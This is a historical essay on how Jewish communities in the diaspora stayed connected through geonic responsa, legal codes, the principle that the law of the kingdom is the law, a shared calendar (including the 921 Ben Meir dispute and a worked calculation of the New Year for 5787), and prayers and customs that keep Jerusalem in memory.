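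In *New Genizah Responsa Revealed*, Stampfer reconstructs a tenth-century case. A merchant from M'sila, in what is now Algeria, was travelling abroad when his wife and son married off his young daughter. By law only the father could do this while she was a minor. When he came home, he did not object. He took the groom into his business, called him "my son" and introduced him as his son-in-law. After about a year the two men quarrelled, and the father declared that there was no marriage, because the girl was still under his authority and he had never accepted a betrothal for her. The groom asked why he had said nothing for a year.

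The question went to Sherira, the gaon of Pumbedita. Letters from North Africa generally travelled through Fustat (Old Cairo), where Joseph Ibn 'Awkal, a dealer in pearls and gems, later represented the academies. According to Goitein's *An Angry Letter from Qayrawan*, Ibn 'Awkal forwarded questions and donations to Baghdad and had the answers copied in his office before sending them on. Cambridge University Library's *Throwback Thursday* describes a letter of 1007 that mentions questions sent with a caravan of Muslim pilgrims bound for Mecca. The journey to Iraq could take a year, according to My Jewish Learning's *Geonic Responsa*, and the academy's scholars then helped prepare the answer.

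Sherira sent M'sila a ruling with supporting passages from the Talmud. Stampfer's article translates the question but not the ruling. Less than a year later, a court in Fez, a thousand kilometres away, asked him about a very similar marriage. Sherira remembered the earlier case and told his clerk to attach an extract from it to the new answer. That extract survived in a manuscript now in Toronto. The fuller text was found in the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue where Jews put worn-out papers instead of destroying them.

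Scholars along the route copied letters addressed to other people, so an answer meant for one town could become a precedent in several. Posen Library's *The Geonim of Babylonia and the Rabbinic Legacy* treats this correspondence as one of the main ways the Babylonian Talmud became authoritative abroad.

Copying could also change a ruling. Hayya, Sherira's son and successor, was asked about performing a circumcision with one cut or with two. He answered in Arabic that it was not *necessary* to cut twice. In the Hebrew translation, printed in the late eighteenth century, he says that it is not *proper* to cut twice, and the translation omits the custom of the land of Israel that the question described. Stampfer, in *A Lost Manuscript, A Forgotten Tradition, and the Power of Modern Technology*, recovered the original from a faded Geniza page by photographing it under different wavelengths of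 light.

The geonim sometimes changed the law on purpose. The Talmud allowed creditors to collect a dead man's debts only from his land, which was of little use to widows and lenders once most Jews in Iraq had moved into trade. In 786 the geonim let them collect from his other property too. The geonim also accepted a kind of payment order that the Talmud had banned, and gave as their reason "lest trade among people cease". A decree of about 650 let a wife who wanted to leave her husband give up part of her marriage settlement, and the court would then force him to divorce her. Sherira was still enforcing this more than three centuries later.

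This authority depended on people continuing to ask for rulings. The academies declined in the eleventh century, and no later institution had the same reach. In a letter of 1140 catalogued by the Princeton Geniza Project, Egyptian judges could not settle a dispute over a house sale because Hayya and Isaac al-Fasi, a great North African jurist, had taken different approaches. One judge suggested that the parties should have obtained a responsum from a third authority.

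### One book for two regions

Judges who could not wait a year for a letter needed a book of answers. Short codes appeared by the ninth century. In the *Mishneh Torah*, finished in about 1178, Maimonides set out the whole of Jewish law in fourteen books of clear Hebrew. He left out most of the arguments and seldom named his sources. He hoped that a person who read the Torah and then his code would need no other book on the law.

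Abraham ben David of Posquières, in southern France, objected that a judge using Maimonides' code could no longer tell whose opinion he was following or why he should prefer it to another. Other scholars in the region admired the code and wrote to Maimonides about its difficulties. The code was supposed to make further reading unnecessary, but it led to a large body of commentary, as later scholars spent centuries putting back the sources he had removed.

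Joseph Karo, whose family left Spain in the expulsion of 1492, tried a different method. He relied mainly on three earlier authorities, al-Fasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Yehiel, and where two of them agreed, he usually ruled their way. This revived the majority vote of the oven story, though the three men were dead and had never sat together as a court. He set out the results in the *Shulhan Arukh* ("Set Table"), printed in Venice in 1565.

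The method favoured Spain and North Africa. Asher had grown up in Germany, but the other authorities could outvote him, and the rulings often went against the customs of German and Polish Jews. Moses Isserles, a rabbi in Kraków, therefore wrote glosses that he called the "Tablecloth", noting where Ashkenazi practice differed. For example, Karo allows rice and beans on Passover, but Isserles adds that Ashkenazi Jews do not eat them. Printers set his notes inside Karo's paragraphs in a different type, so Jews in Salonica and Kraków could consult the same book and follow different customs.

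Some Polish rabbis thought that a judge who ruled from a code without working through the Talmud was not doing his job. Their view lost, but only after later scholars had written commentaries on the *Shulhan Arukh*, one such code. Jewish law never became uniform, but it no longer needed to be, because Jews in each region could see what those in the other did and regard it as legitimate.

### The law of the kingdom

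Codes of Jewish law did not settle what a Jew should do when the king's law was different. The standard answer came from Samuel, a third-century Babylonian rabbi: "The law of the kingdom is the law." Jewish Virtual Library's *Dina de-Malkhuta Dina* traces the principle to a change of rulers in his lifetime, when the more centralised Sasanian Persians replaced Babylonia's tolerant Parthian rulers in 226.

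Sefaria's *Dina d'Malchuta Dina* gives one of the Talmudic passages where Samuel's principle appears, a discussion of a deed of gift drawn up by non-Jews. Jewish law treats such a deed as no better than a broken piece of pottery, yet the recipient's title depends on it. The principle makes the deed valid because the state recognises it.

The principle could override a clear Jewish rule. *Civil Disobedience*, an article in the journal *Tradition*, recounts how Hananel ben Paltiel got permission from the Byzantine emperor Basil II to recover his family's lost possessions. The sages of Bari, in southern Italy, told him that anyone who rescues goods from an invading army may keep them. Hananel quoted Samuel, showed them the emperor's sealed document and won.

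Samuel's principle covered property, contracts and taxes, but the rabbis did not let a king change the rules about food, the Sabbath or marriage. The Talmud also excludes a tax collector who takes whatever he likes, since that is robbery. The principle was still a large concession. It let Jews obey a foreign government as a religious duty, and it kept conflict with the state away from the laws that marked them as Jews.

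Rulers had reasons to make concessions too. In 1084 the bishop of Speyer, who wanted Jewish merchants in his town, gave them a charter that let their own leader judge their disputes. In Poland and Lithuania the communities set up regional courts and councils during the sixteenth century. The kings encouraged this because it made taxes easier to collect, according to *Napoleon's influence on Jewish law*, edited by Walter Jacob and Moshe Zemer. The king demanded a lump sum, and Jewish officials divided it among the households, which gave them power over their neighbours that they could use unfairly.

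Communities also passed their own ordinances. The most famous, attributed to Gershom of Mainz (c. 1000), forbade men to have more than one wife. Ashkenazi Jews accepted it as binding, but many Jews in Muslim countries did not.

### The ban

The usual penalty for breaking such an ordinance was the ban, or *herem*. Under its severe form, other Jews could not eat with the offender, trade with him or count him in the quorum for prayer, and they might refuse to circumcise his son or bury him. A community could enforce the ban without a prison, and it worked well as long as the offender could not join another society without changing his religion.

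Because a ban was so easy to pronounce, sensible authorities tried to restrain its use. In a Geniza document translated in Posen Library's *Responsum*, a communal official in the Egyptian town of Qalyub tells Maimonides that an elderly widow has accused a schoolteacher of jokingly asking to sleep with her. She has no witnesses, and both have good reputations. The official asks whether the teacher may clear his name by placing a public ban on anyone who repeats the story or suspects him. In his answer, written on the same sheet, Maimonides rejected the widow's testimony. He ruled that the teacher could ban by name a person who had slandered him in public, but could not ban people for their suspicions. He added that it would be better to stop the gossip and pronounce no ban at all.

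The ban lost its force when people had somewhere else to go. The Portuguese Jews of Amsterdam expelled the young Baruch Spinoza in 1656 with a long series of curses. He did not ask to be taken back, and he lived the rest of his life among Christians without converting.

### Laws for a country they had left

Most of the Torah's agricultural laws apply only in the land of Israel, including the law that fields must lie fallow every seventh year, so no court in Cologne or Baghdad could enforce that law. Jews abroad studied these laws but did not practise them. The seventh year also cancels debts, and the rabbis considered this binding on lenders wherever they lived. To keep credit available, they let lenders transfer their loans to a court, which could still collect them. Sherira reports, in the letter translated as Posen Library's *Epistle*, that Samuel allowed only two courts in Babylonia to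 issue the deed needed for this transfer.

Maimonides treated the laws of sacrifice, tithes and kingship as carefully as the laws in daily use. Karo left out the laws of the Temple and the king because he was writing for people who had neither. His *Shulhan Arukh* was therefore a good guide to life in exile but offered little help with ending it. Scholars, however, continued to study the laws it omitted. When Jewish farmers in Palestine reached the sabbatical year of 1888–89, rabbis already had detailed rules to argue over. Some let the farmers sell their fields to non-Jews for the year, and others told them to stop work.

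### Karaites, informers and citizens

The Karaites, a movement that formed in the Islamic world in the eighth and ninth centuries, posed the most serious challenge to rabbinic law from within Judaism. They accepted the Hebrew Bible but rejected the Oral Torah as a human invention. They argued that if God had given the rabbis their law, the rabbis would not disagree about it so often.

The Jews of Kairouan in Tunisia passed this challenge on to Sherira, who answered in 986 or 987 with a long history of rabbinic learning. According to Chernick's *The Epistle of R. Sherira Gaon*, he argued that the ancient tradition had contained no disputes. They began when the pupils of Hillel and Shammai, two teachers of the first century BCE, failed to study hard enough, and wars and upheaval made things worse. The argument is weak because Sherira relied on the Talmud's own account of the past, which the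 Karaites did not believe. It also fits badly with the oven story, in which the greatest scholars disagree and nobody attributes this to a lack of study. Chernick notes that Sherira also had a financial motive, since Kairouan had its own scholars by then and was sending the academies less money.

But the Karaites could not live by scripture alone either. The Torah forbids work on the Sabbath without defining "work", so they needed interpreters, and in time they had jurists and traditions of their own. Their break with rabbinic Jews was also incomplete. Some Karaites had their documents drawn up in rabbinic courts, and in marriage contracts from the Geniza, Karaite and rabbinic spouses promise to respect each other's festivals. The Karaites flourished for several centuries and then dwindled to a small minority.

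Jewish courts were more vulnerable to the governments that licensed them. A king who expelled his Jews also abolished their courts, as happened in England in 1290 and in Spain in 1492. Informers who denounced Jews to the authorities could also do great damage, and Jewish law treated them as a mortal threat. In 1379, Jewish leaders in Castile obtained a royal warrant to execute an informer without telling the new king, Juan I, that the man was Joseph Pichon, a tax official with friends at court. The king had those responsible put to death and took criminal cases away from the Jewish courts.

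Emancipation succeeded where hostile kings had failed in ending Jews' separate legal jurisdiction, because it gave most Jews something they wanted. France made its Jews citizens in 1790 and 1791 on the understanding that they would give it up. In 1806 Napoleon put twelve questions to an assembly of Jewish notables, including whether Jews considered France their country and whether their divorces were valid without a French court. The following year he convened a "Great Sanhedrin" of seventy-one members, about two-thirds of them rabbis, to turn the answers into religious rulings.

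The Sanhedrin declared that the Torah's religious laws were permanent but that its political laws had lapsed when the Jews ceased to have a state. Samuel's principle had not traditionally applied to family law, but the Sanhedrin told rabbis not to perform a marriage before the civil ceremony or a divorce before the civil decree.

Other governments followed. Prussia ended rabbinic jurisdiction in 1812, and Russia abolished the official Jewish communal boards in 1844. In Muslim countries, rabbinic courts often kept control of marriage and divorce for much longer. In western Europe, a Jew could now ignore a rabbi's judgment and remain a citizen with a job and neighbours. A rabbi could still rule that a woman with a civil divorce was married until her husband gave her a Jewish one, but he could no longer force the husband to do so the way the geonim in Iraq had.

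## How a shared calendar kept distant communities in step

Jews in Salonica and Kraków could follow different rules about eating rice on Passover, but they could hardly keep the festival on different dates. The Torah forbids leavened bread during Passover, and food and work on the Day of Atonement. If two towns kept different dates, the people of each would see their neighbours breaking some of their gravest laws. Something like this had happened even before 70 CE. According to the notes to *Control the Calendar, Control Judaism* (2024), several of the Dead Sea Scrolls use a solar year of 364 days, and in one the writer accuses a "Wicked Priest" of disrupting his sect on its Day of Atonement, which was presumably an ordinary day for the priest.

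The Torah dates its festivals by the day of a lunar month. Passover, for example, starts in the middle of the month of Nisan. New moons are about 29½ days apart, so a month has either 29 or 30 days, and somebody has to decide which. Twelve lunar months are about eleven days shorter than a solar year. To keep Passover in the spring, as the Torah requires, somebody also has to add a thirteenth month every two or three years.

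### Witnesses and messengers

According to the Mishnah, a court declared each new month after hearing from people who had seen the crescent moon. Sefaria's *Mishnah Rosh Hashanah 2* describes how witnesses gathered in a large courtyard in Jerusalem, where the judges took them in pairs and questioned each man separately. They asked whether the moon was north or south of the sun, how high it was and which way it tilted. If the two accounts matched, the head of the court said "It is sanctified", and the crowd repeated it. The judges then briefly questioned the remaining pairs, whose evidence they did not need, so that nobody would go home disappointed and stay away the next time. The court also gave the witnesses large meals. In COJS's *Mishnah Rosh ha-Shanah 1:1-9*, Akiva turns back more than forty pairs of witnesses at Lydda, and Gamaliel, the head of the court, reproaches him.

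Signal fires first carried the news of each new month. Men on the Mount of Olives waved burning bundles of cedar, reeds and flax until they saw an answering fire on the next peak, and the signal was passed on in this way towards Babylonia. The Samaritans then lit fires on the wrong nights, so the court switched to messengers. The Mishnah describes this as a past practice, and the chain of beacons may be partly legend, but later practice in the diaspora makes sense only if messengers did carry the dates.

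The court could also be wrong. Two men once testified that they had seen the new moon on the night it was due, although nobody could see it the following night. Gamaliel accepted their testimony. Rabbi Dosa called them false witnesses and compared their claim to saying that a woman had given birth when the next day "her belly is between her teeth". Joshua agreed with Dosa, and rejecting the testimony would have moved the Day of Atonement by a day. Gamaliel ordered Joshua to appear before him, carrying his stick and his money, on the day that was the Day of Atonement by Joshua's count.

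Akiva found Joshua in distress and pointed to a verse in Leviticus about the festivals "which you shall proclaim", which he took to mean that the festivals fall when the court proclaims them, even if it gets the date wrong. Dosa added that anyone who questioned this court would have to question every court since Moses. Joshua picked up his stick and his money and went. In the story of the oven, Joshua tells heaven not to overrule the majority. Here he gives way to a court that was probably wrong about the date, because the rabbis cared more about keeping the same date than about getting it right.

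### The second day

A messenger on foot could not reach Babylonia in the two weeks between the new moon and Passover. Jews there knew that the previous month had lasted either 29 or 30 days, so the festival had to start on one of two days, and they kept both. They kept only one Day of Atonement, since few people could fast for two days running. The New Year falls on the first of its month, before any messenger could set out, so Jews came to keep it for two days even in the land of Israel.

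The rabbis of the Talmud could already calculate the dates, and they asked why anyone still needed a second festival day, in a discussion that My Jewish Learning's *Beitzah 4* follows. The reply from the land of Israel, translated in the Freehof Institute's *yom tov sheni part 1*, was that Jews abroad should keep their ancestors' custom because a government might one day issue a decree that led to confusion. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, explained that if such a decree banned the study of Torah, Jews might forget how to calculate the calendar, and a community that kept only one day might then keep the wrong one.

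The Palestinian Talmud reports a similar letter, in which Rabbi Yose sent the Jews of Alexandria "the order of holidays" and told them not to change their ancestors' custom. Rabbi Yohanan saw the extra day as a punishment. In Sefaria's translation of *Jerusalem Talmud Eruvin 3:9*, the Jewish people complain that they keep two days in Syria because they failed to keep one in their own land, and that they are rewarded for only one.

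Maimonides ruled that the second festival day was now a custom and no longer a response to doubt about the date. Orthodox Jews outside Israel still observe it, while Reform Jews have generally dropped it. An Orthodox family in London therefore avoids bread on the eighth day of Passover, while their cousins in Tel Aviv are eating it again.

### Did Hillel fix the calendar?

Tradition credits the calculated calendar to the patriarch Hillel II. The attribution rests on a letter that Hayya, Sherira's son, wrote in 992, which survives in a later book on the calendar. Hayya wrote that earlier sages had altered the order of the years as they needed, but that nobody had moved it forward or back since the days of Hillel, son of Judah, in a year that corresponds to 358/9. The usual explanation for the change is that war between Rome and Persia had made the roads too dangerous for messengers.

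The letter was written more than six centuries after Hillel's reform, which neither Talmud mentions. Other medieval writers gave different accounts of where the calendar came from. Documents from the intervening centuries cast further doubt on the tradition. In 835/6 the exilarch, the lay head of the Jews of Iraq, sent instructions for the coming year that put Passover on a Tuesday, but today's rules would put it on a Thursday. He also wrote that Jews in Iraq always relied on the authorities in Palestine for such decisions, so that all Israel would keep the same dates. Those decisions would have been unnecessary if the calendar had already been fixed.

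In *Bad calculations* (2024), the historian Sacha Stern describes a small parchment book from the Cairo Geniza that contains two earlier attempts at a calendar. The book must be older than February 939, because a later owner used a blank space to record the birth of a girl called Rachel that month. The first calendar works by simple rules and never calculates the new moon. Its average year is so short that it loses a day against the moon in less than four years.

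In the second, which Stern dates to 842/3 from its worked example, the author tries to find the day of the lunar month on which the equinox falls. The answer should be no more than about 30 days, but he gets 1,191. He assumed exactly 36 extra months in every century, when the true average is about 36.8, and over 4,600 years the error grew to more than three years. If his result were right, Passover would have fallen in midwinter. Stern thinks that this was the best work of its time, and that Jews adopted the present calendar sometime in the ninth century.

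Belenkiy and Kuzenkov (2025), in *Ketubah of Antinoopolis, Letter of Resh Galuta and Aramaic Tombstone Inscriptions from Zoar*, defend Hillel. They reconstruct a calendar calculated from Nisan, in the spring, instead of from Tishri, in the autumn, and test it against eighteen dated tombstones from Zoar, south of the Dead Sea, and two dates in Sherira's history. All but two of the dates fit, and they explain those two by supposing that one of the rules was introduced later. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a reconstruction with adjustable rules is bound to fit twenty dates fairly well. Hillel may have reformed something, but Belenkiy and Kuzenkov date the change to the modern calendar to between 823 and 836, so on either view Jews lived for some 750 years after the Temple's destruction without the calendar they use now.

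### The calculation

Maimonides sets out the method in his code, *Mishneh Torah, Sanctification of the New Month 6* (translated on Sefaria). It starts from the *molad*, the moment of the average new moon. The real new moon may come many hours earlier or later, because the sun and moon do not move across the sky at a constant speed. The day begins at 6 pm, and each hour is divided into 1,080 parts of 3⅓ seconds. The number 1,080 is divisible by every number up to ten except seven. The interval from one molad to the next is always 29 days, 12 hours and 793 parts, which is within about half a second of the modern value. Jews took this figure from the Greek astronomer Ptolemy, who credited the Babylonians.

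In each nineteen-year cycle, twelve years have twelve months and the other seven (the 3rd, 6th, 8th, 11th, 14th, 17th and 19th) have thirteen, for a total of 235. This keeps each month at roughly the same time of year, because 235 lunar months are only about an hour and a half shorter than nineteen years of 365¼ days.

The New Year falls on the day of Tishri's molad, the calculated new moon, unless one of four rules postpones it. Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sanctification of the New Month 7* gives the rules and explains them in its notes. The New Year may not fall on a Sunday, Wednesday or Friday. A Wednesday or Friday New Year would put the Day of Atonement next to a Sabbath, and nobody could bury the dead or pick fresh vegetables for two days running. A Sunday New Year would put a ceremony with willow branches on a Sabbath. If the molad comes at noon or later, the New Year moves to the next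 day, or to the day after that if the next day is forbidden.

The last two rules prevent years that are too long or too short. In an ordinary year, a molad on Tuesday at 9 hours 204 parts or later moves the New Year to Thursday, because the year would otherwise last 356 days, one more than the maximum. In the year after a leap year, a molad on Monday at 15 hours 589 parts or later moves the New Year to Tuesday, because that leap year would otherwise last 382 days, one fewer than the minimum.

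### The New Year of 5787

Jewish years count from a traditional date for the creation of the world. The first molad fell on a Monday, at 5 hours 204 parts. By the start of the year 5787, 5,786 years had passed, or 304 full 19-year cycles and ten more years, three of them leap years. That is 304 × 235 + 7 × 12 + 3 × 13 = 71,563 months.

The rules depend only on the day of the week, so the person doing the calculation can drop whole weeks at every step. Maimonides gives the remainders as 2 days, 16 hours and 595 parts for a cycle; 4 days, 8 hours and 876 parts for an ordinary year; and 5 days, 21 hours and 589 parts for a leap year. Sunday counts as day 1.

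| Step | Days | Hours | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First molad (Monday) | 2 | 5 | 204 |
| 304 cycles, without whole weeks | 5 | 15 | 520 |
| 7 ordinary years, without whole weeks | 2 | 13 | 732 |
| 3 leap years, without whole weeks | 3 | 16 | 687 |
| Total, after carrying and dropping whole weeks | 7 | 2 | 1,063 |

The molad therefore fell on Saturday at 2 hours 1,063 parts, counted from 6 pm on Friday, or about 8.59 on Friday evening. No rule postpones the New Year, because Saturday is a permitted day, the molad came well before noon, and the last two rules concern only Tuesdays and Mondays. The previous New Year was on 23 September 2025, and an ordinary year has 353, 354 or 355 days, so this one must fall on Saturday 12 September 2026.

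Anyone who can add and subtract can calculate the calendar, according to a note in Sefaria's edition of the Palestinian Talmud. Jews in Melbourne and Buenos Aires will get the same date without writing to each other or to Jerusalem, as long as they use exactly the same rules.

### Thirty-six minutes

In 921 it emerged that Jewish leaders in Palestine and Iraq used different limits for when a molad, the calculated time of the new moon, counted as late. The leaders in Iraq put the limit at noon. Aaron ben Meir, the leader of the Jews in Palestine, put it 642 parts (35 minutes and 40 seconds) after noon. The two limits give the same New Year in about 98 years out of a hundred, which may be why nobody had made an issue of the difference before.

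The disagreement came from a molad two years ahead. *642 Parts* (1990), an article in the journal *Tarbiz*, explains that the molad of autumn 923 was due 237 parts after noon, between the two limits. It fell on a Saturday. Ben Meir could leave the New Year on that day, but the Babylonians had to move it to Monday because Sunday is forbidden. To keep the year that began in autumn 922 from running to 356 days, they also had to start it on a Thursday instead of a Tuesday, which made the year that began in autumn 921 two days longer. The calendar adjusts the length of a year in two early winter months, Marheshvan and Kislev. The Babylonians gave both months 30 days and Ben Meir gave both 29, so by the spring of 922 their calendars were two days apart.

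| Festival | Palestine | Babylonia |
|---|---|---|
| New Year, autumn 921 | Thursday | Thursday |
| Passover, spring 922 | Sunday | Tuesday |
| New Year, autumn 922 | Tuesday | Thursday |
| New Year, autumn 923 | Saturday | Monday |
| New Year, autumn 924 | Thursday | Thursday |

Nobody knows for certain where the 642 parts came from. Hayyim Bornstein, who reconstructed the dispute in 1904, thought that Ben Meir was adjusting Babylonian time to Jerusalem time, but the usual medieval estimate of the distance implied a difference of 56 minutes. *642 Parts* revives his theory by pointing out that the true difference is just under 36 minutes and that at least one tenth-century Muslim geographer had the distance about right. The match with 642 parts is impressive, but Ben Meir would have had to know the better figure and prefer it. The number 642 was also familiar from contemporary calendar tables,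 which may be the simpler explanation.

Ben Meir's *Letter on the Calendar Controversy* sets out his rules and claims that the right to fix the dates belongs to the land of Israel. He had a good case, because less than a century earlier the exilarch himself had deferred to Palestine and set a Passover date that the noon limit would have ruled out.

Saadia, a scholar from Egypt who later headed the academy of Sura, was in Aleppo when he heard of Ben Meir's plan. He wrote to Ben Meir to object, went on to Baghdad, and joined the exilarch and the heads of the academies in a campaign of letters. In one letter, which *Pesach Celebrated Two Days Apart in Eretz Yisroel and Bavel* quotes, he warned that Jews would be eating leavened bread on Passover and working on the Day of Atonement. Even his former pupils in Fustat kept the Palestinian dates. Penn Libraries, which holds part of a copy of his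 letters to them, explains that they had seen the new crescent early. Because the Babylonian months started two days later, the sighting seemed to support Ben Meir's dates.

Karaites enjoyed the dispute. Sahl ben Matzliah, writing a few decades later, reported that the two sides had cursed and excommunicated each other, and that some people in each country followed the other's dates. An anonymous Karaite in the Posen Library's *Narrative of the Calendar Controversy* says the Babylonians split into seven groups, and he treats the dispute as proof that Jews needed the Karaite calendar. He is the only source to say that it lasted until 924, when the two calendars agreed again. They would have agreed whatever anyone argued, because both sets of rules gave the same New Year that autumn.

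### Who won?

In *The Jewish calendar controversy of 921/2 CE*, Stern (2019) re-edited all the known fragments, found new ones and disputed the traditional account, in which Saadia crushed Ben Meir and saved the unity of the calendar. Bornstein had never seen the manuscripts and relied on faulty editions. In a 2018 lecture, Stern argued that the exilarch and the academies ran the campaign and that Saadia's part was marginal, as his own letters suggest. He also thinks the exilarch, not Saadia, produced the Babylonians' official account. According to Posen Library's *The Book of the Calendar Controversy*, this work has vowel signs and chanting marks, like other works meant for reading aloud in public.

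Stern found no evidence of a Babylonian victory, and he traces the idea mainly to a 1920s biography of Saadia. Even by the official account, its own side could not destroy every copy of Ben Meir's writings. The two sets of rules again gave different dates for the New Year of 927, when the molad fell 214 parts after noon on a Thursday. Hayya mentions Ben Meir's "error" in connection with that year, but no public quarrel seems to have followed. Scribes in Egypt were still producing calendar manuals with the 642-part limit at the end of the eleventh century.

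Stern's account is more convincing, because people do not usually keep copying manuals for an abandoned calendar. The Babylonian rules prevailed gradually, and he thinks the process ended with the Hebrew calendar books of the twelfth century. For well over a hundred years, then, Jews who recognised each other as following the same law used two slightly different calendars, which gave the same dates in most years.

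The calendar that prevailed has an average year slightly longer than the solar year, so the festivals fall about a day later in the season every 216 years. They have moved more than five days since the ninth century. The old court could have corrected this by moving a leap year. Maimonides regarded the calculation as the method for a time without such a court, and no rabbi since has had the authority to change it for everyone.

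## How prayer, fasts and household customs kept Jerusalem in memory

Most dates in the Jewish calendar have their own prayers or customs, and many of these concern the Temple in Jerusalem, which was destroyed in 70 CE. Jews prayed at the times of the Temple's sacrifices, asked God to rebuild Jerusalem after every meal with bread, and left part of a wall unplastered in mourning. Some of these customs date from the first generations after the destruction, but several of the best known, including saying "next year in Jerusalem", are medieval.

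### Substitutes for sacrifice

In Avot de-Rabbi Natan, Joshua walks out of Jerusalem behind his teacher, Yohanan ben Zakkai, sees the ruined Temple and laments that Israel has lost the place where it atoned for its sins. Yohanan tells him not to grieve, because acts of kindness atone just as well, and quotes the prophet Hosea's statement that God desires kindness, not sacrifice. Another passage in the same work, reproduced in hebrewbible.app's *Talmud for Leviticus 1:9*, uses the same verse to rank the study of Torah above burnt offerings.

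Prayer was another substitute for the Temple offerings. The Steinsaltz Center's *Berakhot Daf 26a* translates a Talmudic dispute (Berakhot 26b) over the origin of the three daily prayers. Rabbi Yosei, son of Hanina, credited Abraham with the morning prayer, Isaac with the afternoon prayer and Jacob with the evening prayer. Joshua ben Levi held that the prayers correspond to the Temple's daily offerings, which explains their times. People may say the morning prayer until noon because the priests could bring the morning offering until noon. The evening prayer has no fixed hour because leftover limbs and fat burned on the altar all night. Jews say an additional prayer on Sabbaths and festivals, when the priests brought an additional offering.

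No patriarch was credited with that additional prayer, so the Talmud suggests, as a compromise, that the patriarchs began the prayers and the rabbis later matched them to the offerings. The later matching is plausible, because daily prayer was older than the rabbis. In the Book of Daniel, which most scholars date to the 160s BCE, Daniel prays three times a day. Later jurists extended the comparison with the offerings. According to the Steinsaltz Center's *How the Prayers Were Instituted*, they wanted people to pray in a fixed place, as the priests had sacrificed in one, and warned that an improper thought could spoil a prayer as it could an offering.

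A third substitute for sacrifice was to study its laws. In Posen Library's *Bavli Menaḥot*, a passage from the end of the tractate on offerings (Menahot 110a), a rabbi teaches that whoever studies the law of the sin offering is regarded as having brought one. Elsewhere in the Talmud, God promises to forgive Jews who read the order of the offerings aloud. *Zera Shimshon*, an eighteenth-century Italian commentary translated in *Zera Shimshon 25 Tzav Essay 6* (2024), raises the question of why a sinner should study the offerings in particular, since the Babylonian rabbi Rava had implied that anyone who studies Torah needs no offerings at all. The rabbis never chose between kindness, prayer and study, and none of the three made the Temple unnecessary, since Jews kept praying for its return. People who read a page of Talmud a day reached the passage on studying the sin offering on 1 May 2026,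 and Hadran's *Menahot 110* (2026) discusses it for them.

Yohanan moved other Temple rites elsewhere, as he had done with the ram's horn. At the autumn festival of Tabernacles, people had carried palm branches for seven days in the Temple but only one day outside it. He ruled that everyone should now carry them for seven days, "in memory of the Temple".

Another of Yohanan's rulings assumed the Temple would soon be back. Nobody could eat the new season's grain until the priests had brought a barley offering on the second day of Passover. Without a Temple, the ban would have ended at daybreak, but Yohanan extended it to the whole day. The Talmud explains that if the Temple were rebuilt within the year, people who remembered eating new grain at dawn would do it again, before the priests had made the offering.

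### What Jews asked for every day

The central daily prayer is the *Amidah* ("standing"), a fixed series of blessings that Jews say on their feet. The weekday version once had eighteen blessings and now has nineteen. In the tenth, the worshipper asks God to sound a great horn and gather the exiles from the four corners of the earth. Later blessings ask God to bring back judges like those of old, rebuild Jerusalem, send an heir of King David and restore the Temple service. The Sabbath version leaves out most of the requests, but a man who said every weekday prayer would still ask for the exiles' return about 900 times a year.

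The Talmud relates that a man called Simeon arranged the eighteen blessings in order before Gamaliel at Yavneh. Some of their themes are older. The second book of Maccabees, a Greek work written while the Temple stood, contains a prayer for God to gather the scattered people. The exact wording of the blessings came much later. Early rabbinic works discuss their order and themes, but complete texts survive only from about the ninth century, and those from the land of Israel differ from the Babylonian ones.

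Jews said the Amidah facing Jerusalem. The idea comes from the Bible, where Daniel prays at windows that open towards the city, and King Solomon, dedicating the First Temple, speaks of exiles who will turn towards it. Under a third-century rabbinic rule, Jews abroad face the land of Israel, those in the land face Jerusalem, and those in Jerusalem face the site of the Temple, so that all of them direct their hearts to one place. At Dura-Europos, a Roman garrison town on the Euphrates, archaeologists found a synagogue decorated in about 245. Its Torah niche is in the western wall, towards Jerusalem, with a picture of the Temple painted above it.

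Jews also prayed after meals for Jerusalem to be rebuilt. Deuteronomy tells Israelites to eat their fill and thank God for the good land, and the rabbis made this into a grace of several blessings after any meal with bread. It thanks God for food and for the land, then asks him to rebuild Jerusalem. According to the Talmud, the sages of Yavneh added the last blessing when the Romans finally allowed Jews to bury the dead of Betar, Bar Kokhba's last fortress. Women said this grace as well as men, and children heard it long before they could read.

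### From memory to prayer books

The early rabbis disliked written prayers as much as written law. One saying compares people who write down blessings to people who burn the Torah. A prayer leader knew the themes and closing formulas by heart and had some freedom in between.

Amram headed the academy of Sura from about 857 to 875. A Rabbi Isaac in Spain, far from the academies, asked him for the order of prayers for the whole year. Amram's reply, the *Seder Rav Amram*, is the oldest known Jewish prayer book, with instructions on when and how to say each prayer. It carried Babylonian practice to Spain, and later to France and Germany. But copyists often replaced its prayers with the versions they knew, so scholars can't be sure of Amram's own wording. Saadia produced another prayer book in the tenth century, with instructions in Arabic, and Maimonides included an order of prayer in his law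 code.

None of these became the standard text. Boustan, Kosansky and Rustow (2011), in *Jewish Studies at the Crossroads of Anthropology and History*, point out that attempts to fix the liturgy produced a growing number of competing prayer books. Migration reduced the variety, because Sephardi and Ashkenazi Jews brought their rites with them and often displaced local ones. The rites differed in their poems and many details of wording, but they all included the requests for Jerusalem until Reform Jews began to remove them in the nineteenth century.

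### Passover at home

While the Temple stood, families and groups of friends had a lamb slaughtered there for Passover and ate it that night in Jerusalem. After the Temple was destroyed, they could hold the meal, now called the *seder* ("order"), in any house. The Mishnah already describes four cups of wine, a child's questions, and an answer that starts with Israel's disgrace and ends with its glory.

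Most of the Exodus story told at the Passover seder is a commentary on a passage in Deuteronomy that begins "A wandering Aramean was my father". An Israelite farmer recited the passage when he brought his first fruits to the sanctuary. In *Zakhor* ("Remember", 1982), the historian Yosef Hayim Yerushalmi calls it "capsule history at its best" because it covers the nation's origins, slavery, escape and arrival in the land in a few lines. The seder therefore preserved words from a rite that nobody could perform any more, but not all of them. The traditional *Haggadah*, the book people read from at the seder, stops just before the verse in which the farmer thanks God for bringing Israel "into this place" and giving it the land. Nobody knows for certain why, but a family in Baghdad or Mainz could hardly have said that verse about itself.

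The Haggadah also deals with children who might lose interest, in a passage about four sons reproduced in Sefaria's *Memory*. The wicked son asks what the ritual means "to you", and his father must answer that if the boy had been in Egypt, God would not have rescued him. No one present has ever tasted the Passover sacrifice, but when the wise son asks about the laws, his father teaches him not to eat dessert after it.

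The Haggadah's two wishes for the following year came later. The Aramaic invitation near the start, "This year here, next year in the land of Israel", was in use in Babylonia by about the ninth or tenth century. "Next year in Jerusalem", at the end, is later still. The first known writer to record it at the seder is Isaac Tyrnau, who compiled a book of Ashkenazi customs in Austria in the early fifteenth century. Myers (2014), in *Introduction*, also mentions an earlier book by Yerushalmi on how much the Haggadah's words and pictures have varied over the centuries.

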